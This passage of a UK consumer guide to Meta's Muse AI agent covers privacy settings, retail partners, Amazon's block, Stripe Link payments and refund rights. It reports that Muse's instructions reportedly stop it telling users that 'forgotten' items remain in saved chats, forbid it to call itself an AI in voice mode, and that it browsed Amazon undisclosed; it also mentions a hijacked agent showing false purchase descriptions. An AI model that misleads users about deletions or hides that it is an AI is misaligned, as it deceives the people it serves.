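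Muse needs some of this information to do its job. For example, to plan a dinner around a friend's nut allergy, it needs a note about the friend. Few errands seem to need a record of who has fallen out with whom. The instructions show what Meta tells Muse to write down, but a particular user's files may contain less or be wrong. Users can open their files to check.

A friend whose details are held in a Muse user's virtual machine has no settings to change. The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), published on launch day, said the regulator had told Meta that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. UK law lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, but it is unclear how Meta would find one person's details across other people's virtual machines.

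### Storage, access, training and advertising

Meta makes separate promises about where Muse keeps data, who can read it, whether it is used to train AI models and whether it reaches advertisers. Readers can infer little about one of these from a promise about another. For example, data can stay out of advertising and still be used to train a model.

| Question | Meta's answer | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
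| Where does Muse keep the data? | On the user's own virtual machine, though limited data leaves it to run the AI model and monitor the service | Partial: users and reporters can read many of the files, and Meta pays researchers who find security flaws |
| Can Meta read it? | Yes, when necessary to operate, secure or support the service | No published audit found |
| Does it train Meta's models? | Yes, unless the user turns this off | No published audit found |
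| Does it reach Meta's advertising systems? | No | No published audit found |

The ICO may learn more through a voluntary monitoring scheme that Meta has joined, but it does not appear to have published any results yet.

Muse agents are meant to pass on lessons from their conversations, such as when a reminder works best, after removing names and other identifying details themselves. TIME found this in the agents' instructions, but the answer about storage doesn't mention it. Meta told the magazine that it uses these lessons to improve the product and does not share them directly between users' machines. A lesson about the timing of reminders is harmless, but a story about a rare illness in a small village could identify someone even without a name.

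WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption does not by itself keep Meta out of messages to Muse. It protects a message on its way to the recipient, but a message to Muse ends up on a computer in Meta's cloud, where the answers in the table apply.

GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026) reports Meta's statement at the EU launch on 7 December that it does not train models on interactions containing private messages, including emails and Instagram direct messages. Meta probably makes the same exception in the UK. The exception would not cover symptoms that someone describes to Muse in the chat.

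The advertising promise matters most to many people, given how Meta makes its money. Constantin points out that it is a policy Meta could revoke, and that nothing in the system's design enforces it. Fried (2026), in *Meta's new motto*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg as expecting to profit from Muse "by taking a small fee from transactions". This other source of income gives Meta less reason to use the conversations for advertising, but more reason to want people to buy things.

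The promise is limited to Muse, and Fried notes that not all of Muse's privacy protections extend to people who use Meta AI through Facebook, Instagram or the Meta AI app. It also covers only conversations and data on the virtual machine. Many online shops separately report visits and sales to Meta to measure their advertising. Such a shop could presumably report a purchase made through Muse, just as it would report one the customer made directly.

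### What a shopping request can reveal

People often tell an agent why they want something, a detail they would never type into a shop's search box. A request for "a loose dress for a wedding in May, and folic acid" suggests a pregnancy. Asking for a halal hamper suggests a religion, and asking for a cheap kettle "until the benefits come through" suggests that money is tight.

*AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report on AI in online advertising published eleven days before the UK launch, warns that advertising systems may combine people's conversations with their behaviour and other signals to infer things they have not disclosed and would not expect the system to work out. Some of these inferences may involve special category data, the legal term for sensitive information, such as health, religion or sexual orientation, that has extra protection. The report's central finding is that AI creates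 no new set of data protection requirements for online advertising, although companies may have to apply the existing ones differently.

Muse carries no adverts, so the warning applies to it only indirectly. But Muse makes its own inferences about users to personalise its suggestions, and a connected shop can draw conclusions from their orders. Users can reveal less by leaving out the reason for a purchase. The size, style, budget and date are enough for Muse to find the dress.

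### The critics' case and Meta's reply

Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, wrote that many people suspected Muse was another way for Meta to collect as much personal data as possible. EPIC's *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* also objects to the word "agent", which may wrongly suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's interest, as a solicitor does for a client.

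The way Muse talks may also encourage people to share more personal information. According to TIME, its instructions include "You are becoming someone", and in voice mode it must never call itself an AI. People who think of Muse as a friend will probably tell it more than they would write on a form.

Critics also point to Meta's record. Fried writes that the company's privacy policy once let it use almost everything people did with Meta AI, and that only a new track record can close the resulting "trust gap". Meta's record also includes the Cambridge Analytica case, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. The quiz collected information about both the people who took it and their friends, who were in much the same position as people who email a Muse user today. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the maximum at the time, and the company later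 paid without admitting liability.

A more recent example is Muse Image, an image generator that shares the agent's brand name but is a separate product. It accepted Instagram accounts as prompts, as Engadget's *Meta's new Muse Image model accepts Instagram accounts as a prompt* reported at its American launch. Users could tag a public account and use its content to make a new picture. Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026 and withdrew the account-tagging feature three days later. The law firm CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) gives the main objections: Meta had included people automatically, reportedly did not tell them when someone tagged their account, and had made impersonation easier. It was also unclear whether opting out would delete pictures that other people had already made.

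Meta can fairly say that it listened and responded quickly, but the agent's training setting has the same basic design. Meta uses a person's data for training until they find the setting and turn it off.

A Meta spokesperson told TIME that Muse remembers what matters to a person, "including information about others that you choose to share", and that each user decides how much access it gets and can tell it to forget things. This is a reasonable answer to privacy concerns for users, who can see the files and change the settings, but a weak one for friends whose information they share, because those friends made none of these choices.

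### The confidential version has not arrived

Meta's stronger answer to the critics is the encrypted Muse Confidential VM, which would stop the company from reading the data even if it changed its policy. In September, Axios reported that Meta aimed to release it before the end of 2026. It was not available on 6 October, when TIME published its investigation, and Meta does not appear to have released it by 7 December, so people in the UK are probably using the standard version.

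The confidential version is technically difficult to build because Muse has to send text out of the virtual machine for the AI model to process. Encrypting the machine is not enough if Meta can read the text during that processing. WhatsApp already uses a system called Private Processing for a similar problem. It runs AI features such as message summaries inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer designed to keep out even the company running it.

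When the security firm Trail of Bits audited that system, it found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that flaws could have exposed millions of people's private messages. These findings are a good reason to wait for the outside audits Meta has promised for Confidential VM before connecting anything especially sensitive, but not to dismiss the idea, since audits exist to find such problems.

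Even a perfect version would leave some risks. Muse could still send an email to the wrong person, and shops would still keep their own records. Users might also lose their data if they lost the key, since Meta would have no copy.

### Settings to change, in order

The ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, have joint advice for people using AI agents. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* set out their steps on launch day. The first is to weigh the pros and cons, because an agent that acts alone can magnify its mistakes. For Muse, that means asking whether a job justifies the access. Chasing one £60 refund probably doesn't justify opening years of email when the customer could paste in the order number. A parent who gets five school emails a week may reasonably decide that the access is justified.

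The regulators also suggest starting with the most limited mode and thinking carefully before letting an agent see other people's information. The steps below start with those that prevent problems, followed by those that clean up afterwards.

1. **Connect as few accounts as possible.** Choose read-only access where the job allows it, and check whether the permission ends with the task. KBY Technologies recommends leaving out banking and work email, which also holds information that belongs to the employer. Limiting connections does not remove anything the user has already typed into the chat, or affect what a friend's Muse has noted about them.

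2. **Turn off training.** The switch is under Settings, then Data controls, then "Help improve our AI models". GeekRadar reports that turning it off also keeps earlier interactions out of future development. It cannot take them out of a model that Meta has already trained. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, notes that the ICO accepts this is still an open problem across the industry. It is therefore best to change this setting before giving Muse its first job. Meta does not appear to have said whether the switch also stops the de-identified lessons.

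3. **Review what Muse remembers.** Users can read its notes in the file browser, ask for a copy of the files, and tell it to forget particular things. Forgetting does not necessarily delete the message in which the user mentioned them. TIME found that Muse's instructions tell it not to point this out, so its reply may give the impression that everything has gone. The user has to deal with the saved conversation separately.

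4. **Disconnect accounts that Muse no longer needs.** This stops Muse from reading anything new there, but the notes it has already made may remain. It makes sense to check the memory again after disconnecting, because while an inbox is still connected Muse might recreate a deleted note from the same email.

5. **Delete what is left.** Someone giving up Muse should save any files they want, then delete their conversations and close the account, if the settings allow it. They can also ask Meta to erase their personal data. UK law gives companies a month to respond in most cases, though there are exceptions. Deletion will not recall an email that Muse has sent, cancel an order, or remove the customer's details from a shop's records.

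## Shopping, travel and household tasks with UK companies

Faisal names 15 companies that Meta lined up for the UK launch. Eleven are well-known shopping and travel companies: Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Argos, Currys, Ocado Retail, ASOS, Debenhams Group, JD Sports, Trainline, easyJet and Jet2. The other four are the beauty shops Lookfantastic and Cult Beauty, the sports nutrition brand MyProtein and the parking app JustPark. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) counts 14 partners but names the same eleven. Sainsbury's, Argos and easyJet have also issued statements that show roughly what Muse can do for their customers.

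### Linked accounts and ordinary browsing

If the user has linked an account, Muse can act as a signed-in customer, for example to find an existing booking or repeat the usual shop. Otherwise, it browses the company's website as a signed-out visitor.

It is hard to tell from the partner list which of these a company offers. GeekRadar warns that seeing a familiar brand on the list gives customers little idea of how much of their shopping history Muse can see. The word "connect" is also ambiguous. According to Retail Times' *Customers can now shop at Argos with Meta Muse* (2026), customers connect Argos to Muse and can disconnect it in Muse's settings, but Muse then navigates the Argos website. None of Argos's examples requires a customer's past orders.

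A quick way to check whether Muse has access to a shop account is to ask it what was in the last order. It has access if it can answer from the shop's own records, but if it answers from an old confirmation email, it only has access to the inbox.

| Company | How Muse gets in | What it can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sainsbury's | The supermarket's website, using an approach developed with Meta | Fill a basket to a budget, meal plan or diet; find offers; buy Tu clothing |
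| Argos | The customer connects Argos, and Muse works across its website | Find and compare products; fill a basket |
| easyJet | A connection to easyJet and easyJet holidays | Search live fares and packages; book with permission |
| Ocado Retail | Unclear | Probably groceries, including a repeat order if the account can be linked |
| Marks & Spencer | Unclear | Probably clothing, homeware and gifts |
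| Currys | Unclear | Probably comparing and buying electrical goods |
| ASOS, Debenhams Group, JD Sports | Unclear | Probably finding clothes and shoes in the right size |
| Trainline | Unclear | Probably train searches, tickets and existing bookings |
| Jet2 | Unclear | Probably flights, package holidays and existing bookings |

The first three rows come from the companies' statements. The rest are inferences from what each company sells and from Meta's general description of its partners.

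Debenhams Group had worked with Meta before. Retail Tech Innovation Hub's *Debenhams Group claims Stateside first as it delivers AI driven checkout* describes an American pilot in which customers of brands such as Karen Millen and boohoo could pay without leaving Facebook or Instagram. Because that checkout was inside Meta's apps, the pilot doesn't show what Muse can do on the group's British sites.

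### Repeating a grocery order

A repeat grocery order is rarely identical to the first, because products go out of stock and offers end. This makes the job harder to hand over than it seems, even though the customer has already chosen everything once.

Sainsbury's has said more about how Muse fills a new basket than about repeating past orders. According to Craft, in *Sainsbury’s Partners With Meta To Introduce AI-Powered Grocery Shopping*, Muse uses the supermarket's existing website, with the same range and prices as for other online customers. Muse can pick out products in the Nectar Prices and Aldi Price Match schemes. If Muse can't see the last order, the customer can paste in the list from the confirmation email.

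A good request covers the things that might have changed:

> Repeat my last Sainsbury's order for delivery on Thursday evening. Leave out the nappies and keep the total under £80. If something is out of stock, suggest a replacement, but ask me before changing anything gluten-free. Then list every difference from last time.

The last sentence saves the most work, because six changes are much easier to review than a basket of 45 items. But Muse writes the list of changes and could leave something out, so it's worth comparing the number of items and the total with the basket on the supermarket's page.

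The customer should then check these details:

- Pack sizes and quantities, because "2" might mean two bananas or two bunches.
- The ingredients of any replacement, if someone in the household has an allergy. The product's label is a better guide than Muse's description.
- Whether the Nectar discount appears in the basket. It depends on the customer's Nectar account, and Muse may have found the offer without being able to claim it.
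- The delivery address and slot.

Special offers can also lead an agent to overspend. If one jar costs £3 and two cost £5, an agent told to find the best offers may well choose two. This saves £1 on the second jar, but the customer wanted only one and spends £2 more. "Keep the total as low as possible" is a safer instruction.

Mistakes are best found before the supermarket packs the order, because the usual 14-day right to cancel an online purchase doesn't cover food that goes off quickly. Business Quarter reports that Sainsbury's remains responsible for delivery, amendments, cancellations and customer service, so a customer who spots an error should contact it directly.

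Shoppers can also save typing with Sainsbury's SmartLists, launched in October, which turns meal ideas or a photo of a handwritten list into an online basket. It may be enough for someone who shops at one supermarket and only wants to avoid searching for each item, and it doesn't involve giving Meta access to anything.

### Comparing and buying a gift

Choosing a gift is a better use of an agent, because much of the work is comparing similar products across several shops. Argos sells more than 150,000 products, too many for a shopper to look through, and suggests asking Muse for Christmas ideas within a price range or for a television that suits a particular room and budget.

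Suppose someone wants a digital radio for a grandparent. They might take the job in this order:

1. Describe the person and the limits. "A radio for my grandmother, who has poor eyesight. Large buttons, mains powered, under £60 including delivery, here by 18 December" gives Muse something to rule products out with. "A nice radio" doesn't.
2. Name the shops. Muse could compare Argos with Currys, but the customer can also ask for John Lewis or a local electrical shop. The transaction fees that Meta hopes to earn give it a reason to favour shops that pay them. Naming others is a simple precaution, whether or not Meta ever does this.
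3. Ask for three options, each with its exact model number, the full price and a link. Shops often sell several versions of a product under almost the same name.
4. Open the links. A radio at £54 with £4.95 delivery costs more than one at £57 with free collection, and the cheaper version may lack the large buttons.
5. Check the order that Muse prepares. The seller matters as well as the shop, because some retail websites also carry goods from other companies, which may have their own delivery times and returns process.

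Returns are a particular problem with Christmas presents. If the radio arrives on 1 December, the customer's legal right to change their mind ends on 15 December, ten days before Christmas. Rights over faulty goods last much longer. Many shops extend their returns period for Christmas, so the customer can ask Muse to find the shop's policy and quote the deadline.

### Booking a train or a flight

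Booking travel is the riskiest of these three jobs. A wrong date can make a ticket worthless, and the 14-day right to cancel doesn't apply to train or plane tickets.

To book a train, the customer should tell Muse the stations, the date, the earliest departure, the latest arrival, any railcard and how flexible the ticket must be. The cheapest fare is often an Advance ticket, which is valid on only one train and which the seller generally won't refund if the traveller's plans change. A customer who needs flexibility should therefore ask for something like "the cheapest ticket that lets me come home on any train after 4pm" rather than "the cheapest return".

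Before approving the booking, the traveller should check the ticket type, both dates and that Muse hasn't applied a saved railcard that has since expired, because a discounted ticket isn't valid without a current railcard. Trainline adds a booking fee to many purchases, but train companies sell the same fares on their own websites without one, so the traveller can avoid the fee by using Muse to search and then buying direct.

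When booking flights, easyJet customers can do more through Muse than through ChatGPT. *easyJet Launches Flight and Holiday Search in ChatGPT* (Adams, 2026) describes an October service in which customers search inside the chatbot but complete the booking on easyJet's websites. Muse can complete the booking itself once the customer gives permission, according to *easyJet brings AI-powered travel planning and booking to customers through Meta's Muse* (Falconer, 2026). easyJet's digital director, Ian Chambers, justified the move with company research in which more than half of people had used AI to help plan a trip in the past year. People who plan trips with AI may not want it to pay for them, so the figure is weak evidence of how many customers want this.

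Neither Meta nor easyJet has explained what the final approval screen contains, which payment service handles the booking, or whether the traveller moves to the airline's own checkout, according to Airways Magazine's *easyJet Says Muse Can Book Trips With Customer Approval*. The magazine had not tested the process.

So a first-time user should watch the browser session and pause at the payment page. The details to check there are:

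- Each passenger's name, exactly as it appears in their passport.
- The airports. A search for "London" could produce Gatwick, Luton, Stansted or Southend.
- The dates and local times, especially for flights that land after midnight.
- Bags and seats. A fare that covers only a small cabin bag may stop being the cheapest once a suitcase goes on.

After paying, the traveller should look for a confirmation from the airline and enter the booking reference on its website, because a message from Muse that the trip is booked isn't proof of a ticket. Someone who buys a package holiday with a flight should also receive an ATOL certificate, which shows that they are financially protected if the company collapses.

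### Email and energy bills

Meta's other UK examples depend less on partner companies. In its school calendar demonstration, Muse searches a sample inbox for messages from a school. A parent using their own inbox could name the school and the child's year group, and ask Muse to copy the sentence each date came from. The parent could then easily check that "Year 4 trip, Friday 11th" is in the calendar on the right Friday, for the right child. Read-only access to the inbox is enough.

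It is harder to check whether Muse has found a cheaper energy deal. None of the 15 partners is an energy supplier or price comparison site, so Muse would presumably browse ordinary websites. It needs the postcode, the current tariff, any exit fee and the home's annual energy use, which are usually on a bill. Without the annual use, it may choose the tariff with the lowest unit rate, which isn't always the cheapest.

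For example, using invented prices, a home that uses 2,700 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year might pay 25p per unit and a standing charge of 55p a day, which comes to £675 + £200.75 = £875.75 a year. A rival tariff at 24p per unit and 65p a day has a lower unit price but costs £648 + £237.25 = £885.25. Users who ask Muse to show this sum for each tariff can easily spot a bad recommendation.

Muse can chase a refund from any company that answers email, even one that isn't a partner. But shops can refuse to let Muse use their websites, and the largest online shop already has.

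### Amazon blocks Muse

On 20–21 September 2026, less than two weeks after the American launch, Amazon blocked Muse from its shopping site. Amazon said that Muse did not disclose that it was an AI agent and that Meta had not given notice before sending it to the site. Amazon also objected to how Muse handled customers' login details.

The complaint about identity is partly technical. A browser sends each website a description of what software it is, but that description can be false or match an ordinary copy of Chrome. An agent can identify itself more reliably by adding a cryptographic signature to its requests, as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has done since 2025. The shop can then recognise the agent and apply different rules to it, but can also block it more easily, which gives the agent's maker a reason not to identify it.

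Meta has a better answer on login details, since the agent never receives the real passwords. But the login is still on a computer in Meta's cloud. If someone broke into that computer, Amazon could receive fraudulent orders that appeared to come from genuine customers.

The lack of notice is a matter of business courtesy more than security. Meta acted differently in Britain, where it had deals with retailers before the launch. Mark Given of Sainsbury's said the supermarket could help to shape how Muse shops on its site, rather than "leaving an agent to find its own way around our website".

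Amazon had treated other companies similarly. During 2025 it changed its website's instructions to automated visitors to exclude AI tools from several firms, including Google and OpenAI. That November it sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an agent that can shop for users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The judge found that Comet probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

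Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that he expected the company to work with outside agents over time, but complained that they often got prices and delivery estimates wrong. Amazon also has its own shopping agent, a feature called "Buy for Me" that buys goods from other companies' websites. In early 2026 some small retailers objected that Amazon had listed their products without asking.

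Two months after the block, Amazon was not among Meta's UK partners. British users should not count on Muse being able to shop there.

### Can a shop refuse an agent that its customer has sent?

The shop's best argument is that it owns the website and has to pay for the return and answer the complaint if an agent orders the wrong item. It also needs to tell real customers from thieves, which is harder when both connect through a computer in a data centre. Amazon argued in the Perplexity dispute that shopping agents should work openly with shops, as delivery apps already do with restaurants and travel agents do with airlines. Airlines have similar worries. According to Airways Magazine, United Airlines announced on 11 November that it was acting against unauthorised AI agents, citing the security of customers' accounts. The magazine adds that easyJet's deal with Meta doesn't give Muse permission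 to use other airlines' systems.

The strongest argument for letting customers use agents is that people have always been able to send someone else to the shops. Perplexity made this argument for Comet, saying that if a person may log in, compare prices and buy, the software they choose should be allowed to do the same for them. Shops also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Amazon earned more than $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from brands that pay to appear in search results, and an agent looking for the cheapest suitable kettle may ignore those adverts. If every shop could insist on a deal first, Muse would compare only the shops that had signed one, and small retailers might never get the chance to sign.

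Much depends on whether the visitor is the customer or Meta. The argument that an agent is just the customer's tool is stronger for Comet, a browser that runs on the user's own computer, than for Muse. With Muse, Meta looks more like an intermediary between the shop and its customer, because it runs the agent in its own cloud, keeps the login there and hopes to earn money from the purchases.

UK law seems to favour the shop. Businesses can generally choose whom to sell to, provided they don't discriminate unlawfully, and can set conditions for using their websites. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and a Dutch price comparison site, the EU's highest court ruled that a website owner could use contract terms to restrict automated copying of its data, even where database law didn't protect that data. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes it an offence to knowingly access a computer's data without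 authorisation, though it is unclear whether a customer's permission would be enough to authorise an agent.

The law may limit a company's freedom to block agents. A dominant company that blocked rival agents to protect its own could face a competition case. A disabled customer who relied on an agent to shop might argue that the Equality Act requires the shop to make an adjustment. Neither argument appears to have been tested for shopping agents.

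Banking offers a model for a compromise. UK banks must let authorised companies access a payment account when the customer agrees, and those companies must identify themselves to the bank. Parliament has not created a similar general right for shopping accounts. Such a rule would address much of Amazon's complaint and make it harder for Amazon to refuse an agent just because it belongs to a competitor.

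Until then, the customer carries some of the risk, because a shop that forbids agents might restrict the account of a customer who uses one. If a shop blocks Muse or bans agents in its terms, the safest approach is for the customer to have Muse do the research elsewhere and then buy in person.

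## Paying at checkout through Stripe's Link

At shops that allow Muse, the agent pays mainly through Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The user saves a card in Link once, and Link gives Muse a substitute for it for each purchase, so neither Muse nor the shop receives the real card number.

British users may know the wallet as Onelink. Stripe changed the name in the UK on 30 May 2026, and Stripe's *What is Onelink?* confirms that the service stayed the same.

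Some people in the UK may not be able to use Link with Muse yet. Faisal reports that Meta named Link as a way to pay at the UK launch. But on 23 November, the day before the launch, Link's agent wallet was still listed as being for people who had created their accounts in the US, Canada, Mexico, Japan or Singapore. The list also left out Australia, where Muse had launched a week earlier, so Stripe may just have been slow to update it. Anyone who sees "Not available in your region" when connecting Link can still have Muse fill a basket, then pay on the shop's own website. Changing the address on a Link account won't help, because access depends on the country where the user first opened it.

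### From saved card to paid order

Suppose Muse has put the size 4 football boots in a basket and the parent wants to pay through Link. The steps below come from Link's help page and Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*. Stripe wrote the guide for services with American and Canadian customers, so the screens may differ in the UK.

1. The parent connects Link from inside Muse, enters identification and payment details, and sets up a passkey, a login that stays on the phone and usually opens with a face or fingerprint.
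2. Muse reaches the checkout and works out how the shop takes payment.
3. Muse sends Link a "spend request" with the amount, the shop and a description of the purchase.
4. The parent approves or refuses it. Link insists on a passkey, face or fingerprint check and does not accept a password.
5. Link puts a hold on the parent's card for the approved amount, which the bank has to authorise, and issues the substitute.
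6. Muse pays the shop with the substitute, and the bank authorises the final cost. Some shops collect the money later. If a shop hasn't done so within seven days, the hold expires and the parent pays nothing.

At the US launch, Stripe said that users approve the total in the chat with Muse. The parent probably taps "approve" there, then confirms with a face or fingerprint.

More than a million businesses accept Link. At those with a suitable checkout, Muse can use a token, a code that stands in for the card and completes the whole payment page, including the addresses. At other shops, Link issues a one-time card number, which Muse types into the ordinary card form.

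According to Stripe, the parent has 30 minutes to respond. Link says 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another, perhaps because Stripe's software for agents stops waiting after 10 minutes unless the developer changes the setting. Ten minutes is the safer assumption. An expired request costs nothing, but the boots may sell out in the meantime.

Approval doesn't guarantee an order either. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a test from the week of the American launch, in which Muse routed payment through Link but completed none of three errands: toilet paper from Amazon, a Domino's pizza and a restaurant booking. Three attempts in the first week are weak evidence of how Muse performs now, but they show why Link tells users to check both their Link activity and the shop's order history before approving a second request for the same thing, since they could otherwise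 pay twice.

### What each company sees

| Who | What they see | What they should not see |
|---|---|---|
| Muse | The basket, shop, total and delivery address | The real card number |
| Meta | Potentially whatever is on the user's virtual machine, within the limits of its own policy | The real card number |
| Stripe | The real card, amount, shop and description of the purchase | The rest of the chat with Muse |
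| The shop | The order, name, addresses and substitute card or token | The real card number |
| The user's bank | The amount, date and name of the shop, sometimes with "LINK*" in front | Normally, the individual items |

Some of these entries are inferences from how card payments usually work. Stripe learns more than a card company normally would, because the agent has to write at least 100 characters describing what it is buying and why. If a parent has told Muse about a child's foot condition, the description might mention it, which is another reason to leave such details out of a shopping request.

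Link can also let an agent analyse its user's past transactions. Link's *Privacy Center* describes this separately from approving a purchase. Muse doesn't need this history to buy football boots, so users can refuse access if it's requested.

### Limits on the substitute card

Stripe documents some of the limits on the substitute more clearly than others:

- The amount has a ceiling. If a charge exceeds it, Stripe tells the agent to make a new request for the correct sum. However, Link's support team also handles complaints from people charged more than they approved, so the ceiling evidently doesn't catch everything.
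- The request for a card number must name the shop and its web address, and Stripe calls the card "scoped to the approved purchase". It doesn't appear to explain whether the bank network would refuse the card at a different shop.
- The substitute expires. In Stripe's sample request, the card number lasts 12 hours. A token lasts up to 30 minutes.
- A card number works only once. This should stop a free trial from turning into a monthly charge on that card, though the customer could still owe the money under the contract.

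Stripe also sets limits per transaction, per day and per 30 days. They vary between users, who can't raise the daily one.

Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* advertises another option, in which the user approves a budget and lets the agent spend it. Meta requires approval for each purchase, so Muse probably doesn't use that option.

### A worked purchase

None of these limits covers the item itself. Suppose, using invented prices, that the boots cost £42, a pair of shin pads £8 and standard delivery £3.95. The parent approves £53.95, but something changes before Muse pays.

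| Change | New total | What a £53.95 limit does |
|---|---|---|
| Only next-day delivery is left, at £7.95 | £57.95 | Stops the payment, which is £4 too high |
| The boots sell out and Muse picks a £49 pair | £60.95 | Stops the payment, which is £7 too high |
| The boots sell out and Muse picks a £40 pair in another colour | £51.95 | Nothing, because the total has fallen |

In the first two cases, Muse can ask Link to raise the amount if it hasn't used the card yet. The parent then gets a second request for the full new total, not just the extra £4 or £7. Sometimes Link can't raise an approved amount, and Muse has to cancel and start again.

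The third case is the worrying one because Muse ought to ask before swapping the boots, but the payment system won't require it to. Link tells users that they are approving only an amount and are responsible even if the agent buys a different product from the one it showed them.

Approving a limit well above the expected total makes this worse. Some checkouts show the delivery charge only after the buyer enters a card, so an agent may ask for a slightly higher limit. If the parent had approved "up to £60", the next-day delivery would have gone through at £57.95 without a second request. Stripe lets agents list each item on the approval screen but doesn't require it, so the parent may see only a total and a short description. A useful instruction to the agent is "Ask me again if any item, size, seller or delivery date changes, even if the total goes down."

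Groceries are harder because the supermarket may substitute products while packing, after Muse has finished. If the final bill is lower than the approved total, the customer should pay the lower amount. If it is higher, they should compare the receipt with the approved total and contact Link about any excess.

### Shop Pay and PayPal

Shop Pay, Shopify's checkout service, uses the card and delivery address a shopper has already saved with it, so it may suit people who have bought from small online brands. *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) reported the deal on 22 September, two weeks after the American launch.

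Shop Pay works only at Shopify shops that support it, while a one-time card from Link should work on most card forms. Shop Pay's advantage is better product information. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* describes Muse searching Shopify's own catalogue and completing the purchase inside the app. According to PPC Land, Juozas Kaziukėnas, an entrepreneur who examined Muse's code, wrote on LinkedIn that the catalogue is exact, while browsing ordinary web pages is slow and fragile. An agent ordering size 4 boots is less likely to make a mistake with a catalogue entry than with a drop-down menu on a busy page.

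Kaziukėnas also found a third method, in which Muse's browser types card details into whatever form the shop provides. Users could choose "Allow" or "Deny" for each method, and anyone who declined all three could pay on the shop's website themselves.

PayPal announced its own partnership with Meta on 22 September, as PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) reported. Two months later, Meta still described PayPal as "coming soon" in the UK, and it does not appear to have become available there by early December.

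### Unauthorised payments and approved mistakes

UK law treats unauthorised payments differently from approved purchases that turn out to be wrong. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a customer has authorised a payment only if they consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank or other payment provider. If they didn't, the provider must normally refund them by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment. Customers should report the problem immediately, and within 13 months at the latest. If the provider disagrees, it has to prove its case, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough.

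A parent therefore has a strong claim if they never saw an approval request, but a weak one if they approved £53.95 and received blue boots instead of red ones, because the bank took the amount they agreed to. Link's face or fingerprint check also makes it harder to argue that a child picked up the phone and approved the payment.

Some cases in between are harder, such as when a hijacked Muse shows the correct total beside a false description. For credit cards, the Consumer Credit Act 1974 protects customers against losses caused by "another person" who isn't acting as their agent. Muse is not legally a person, and a court might treat its payment as the customer's own act because the customer chose the tool and gave it the job. No UK court appears to have decided this for an AI shopping agent.

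In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a related question about cryptocurrency trades that two companies' software had made at absurd prices. The court treated the software as a tool and looked at what its programmer had known. But unlike Muse, that software followed fixed rules, and the decision doesn't bind British courts.

Bank authentication gives customers some further protection. For many online payments, UK banks must check two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. The check must also be tied to the specific amount and recipient. Link's own approval may not satisfy the bank, and Stripe's instructions allow for an extra check through 3D Secure, the system that sends customers to their banking app. If the bank skips a check that the law requires,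 it generally can't make an innocent customer bear the loss from an unauthorised payment.

Customers should complete the bank's check themselves and never paste a security code into the chat. A bank could argue that someone who gave the code to an agent had been grossly negligent, or had agreed to the payment.

A purchase with a one-time card may involve two payments, one from the customer's bank to Link and another from Link to the shop. The bank may see nothing wrong with the first, so it makes sense to report an unauthorised payment to both the bank and Link on the same day. It also makes sense to disconnect Muse in the Link app, which cancels any unused cards.

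### Chargeback and section 75

If the payment was authorised but the shop didn't deliver, or sent something faulty, the customer should contact the shop first. Link offers to review a case if the shop hasn't replied within 48 hours. The customer can also ask their bank for a chargeback, in which the bank tries to recover the money from the shop's bank. Chargeback covers debit and credit cards, but it isn't a legal right because it comes from the rules of card networks such as Visa and Mastercard. The time limit is often 120 days, and the shop can contest the claim. Chargeback won't usually help if the shop sent exactly what Muse ordered.

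Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act gives stronger protection. If a single item costs more than £100 and up to £30,000, and the customer pays at least part of the price by credit card, the card company is jointly responsible if the shop breaks the contract. A customer who buys a £180 coat from a shop that then goes bust can claim the £180 from the card company.

Paying through Link may weaken Section 75 protection, which depends on a connection between the card company, the customer and the shop. Another company in the middle can break that connection. In *Steiner v National Westminster Bank* (2022), the High Court rejected a claim over a timeshare because the card payment had gone to a trustee company instead of the seller. Link's one-time card could raise a similar problem if Link charges the customer's credit card and then pays the shop. Paying with a token at a shop that accepts Link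 looks safer, because Stripe may just be processing the credit card for that shop. "LINK*" before the shop's name on a bank statement suggests that Link took the payment. Courts don't appear to have ruled on either arrangement.

For anything over £100, the safest choice is to let Muse fill the basket, then pay by credit card on the shop's own page. This takes a minute or two and avoids any argument over whether section 75 applies. Anyone who uses Link should check which payment method it will charge. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the wallet can draw on bank accounts as well as cards, and a payment straight from a bank account isn't covered by section 75 or card chargeback.

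If the bank or card company refuses a claim, the customer can complain to it and then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free, normally within six months of the company's final response.

### Cancelling an order that Muse got wrong

For most of Muse's shopping mistakes, the right to cancel is more useful than any card protection. The customer needs no reason to cancel within the usual 14 days, so it doesn't matter whether Muse or the parent chose the wrong colour. The shop must refund the item and standard delivery. The customer often has to pay the return postage, and can't cancel personalised goods, such as boots with a child's name on them.

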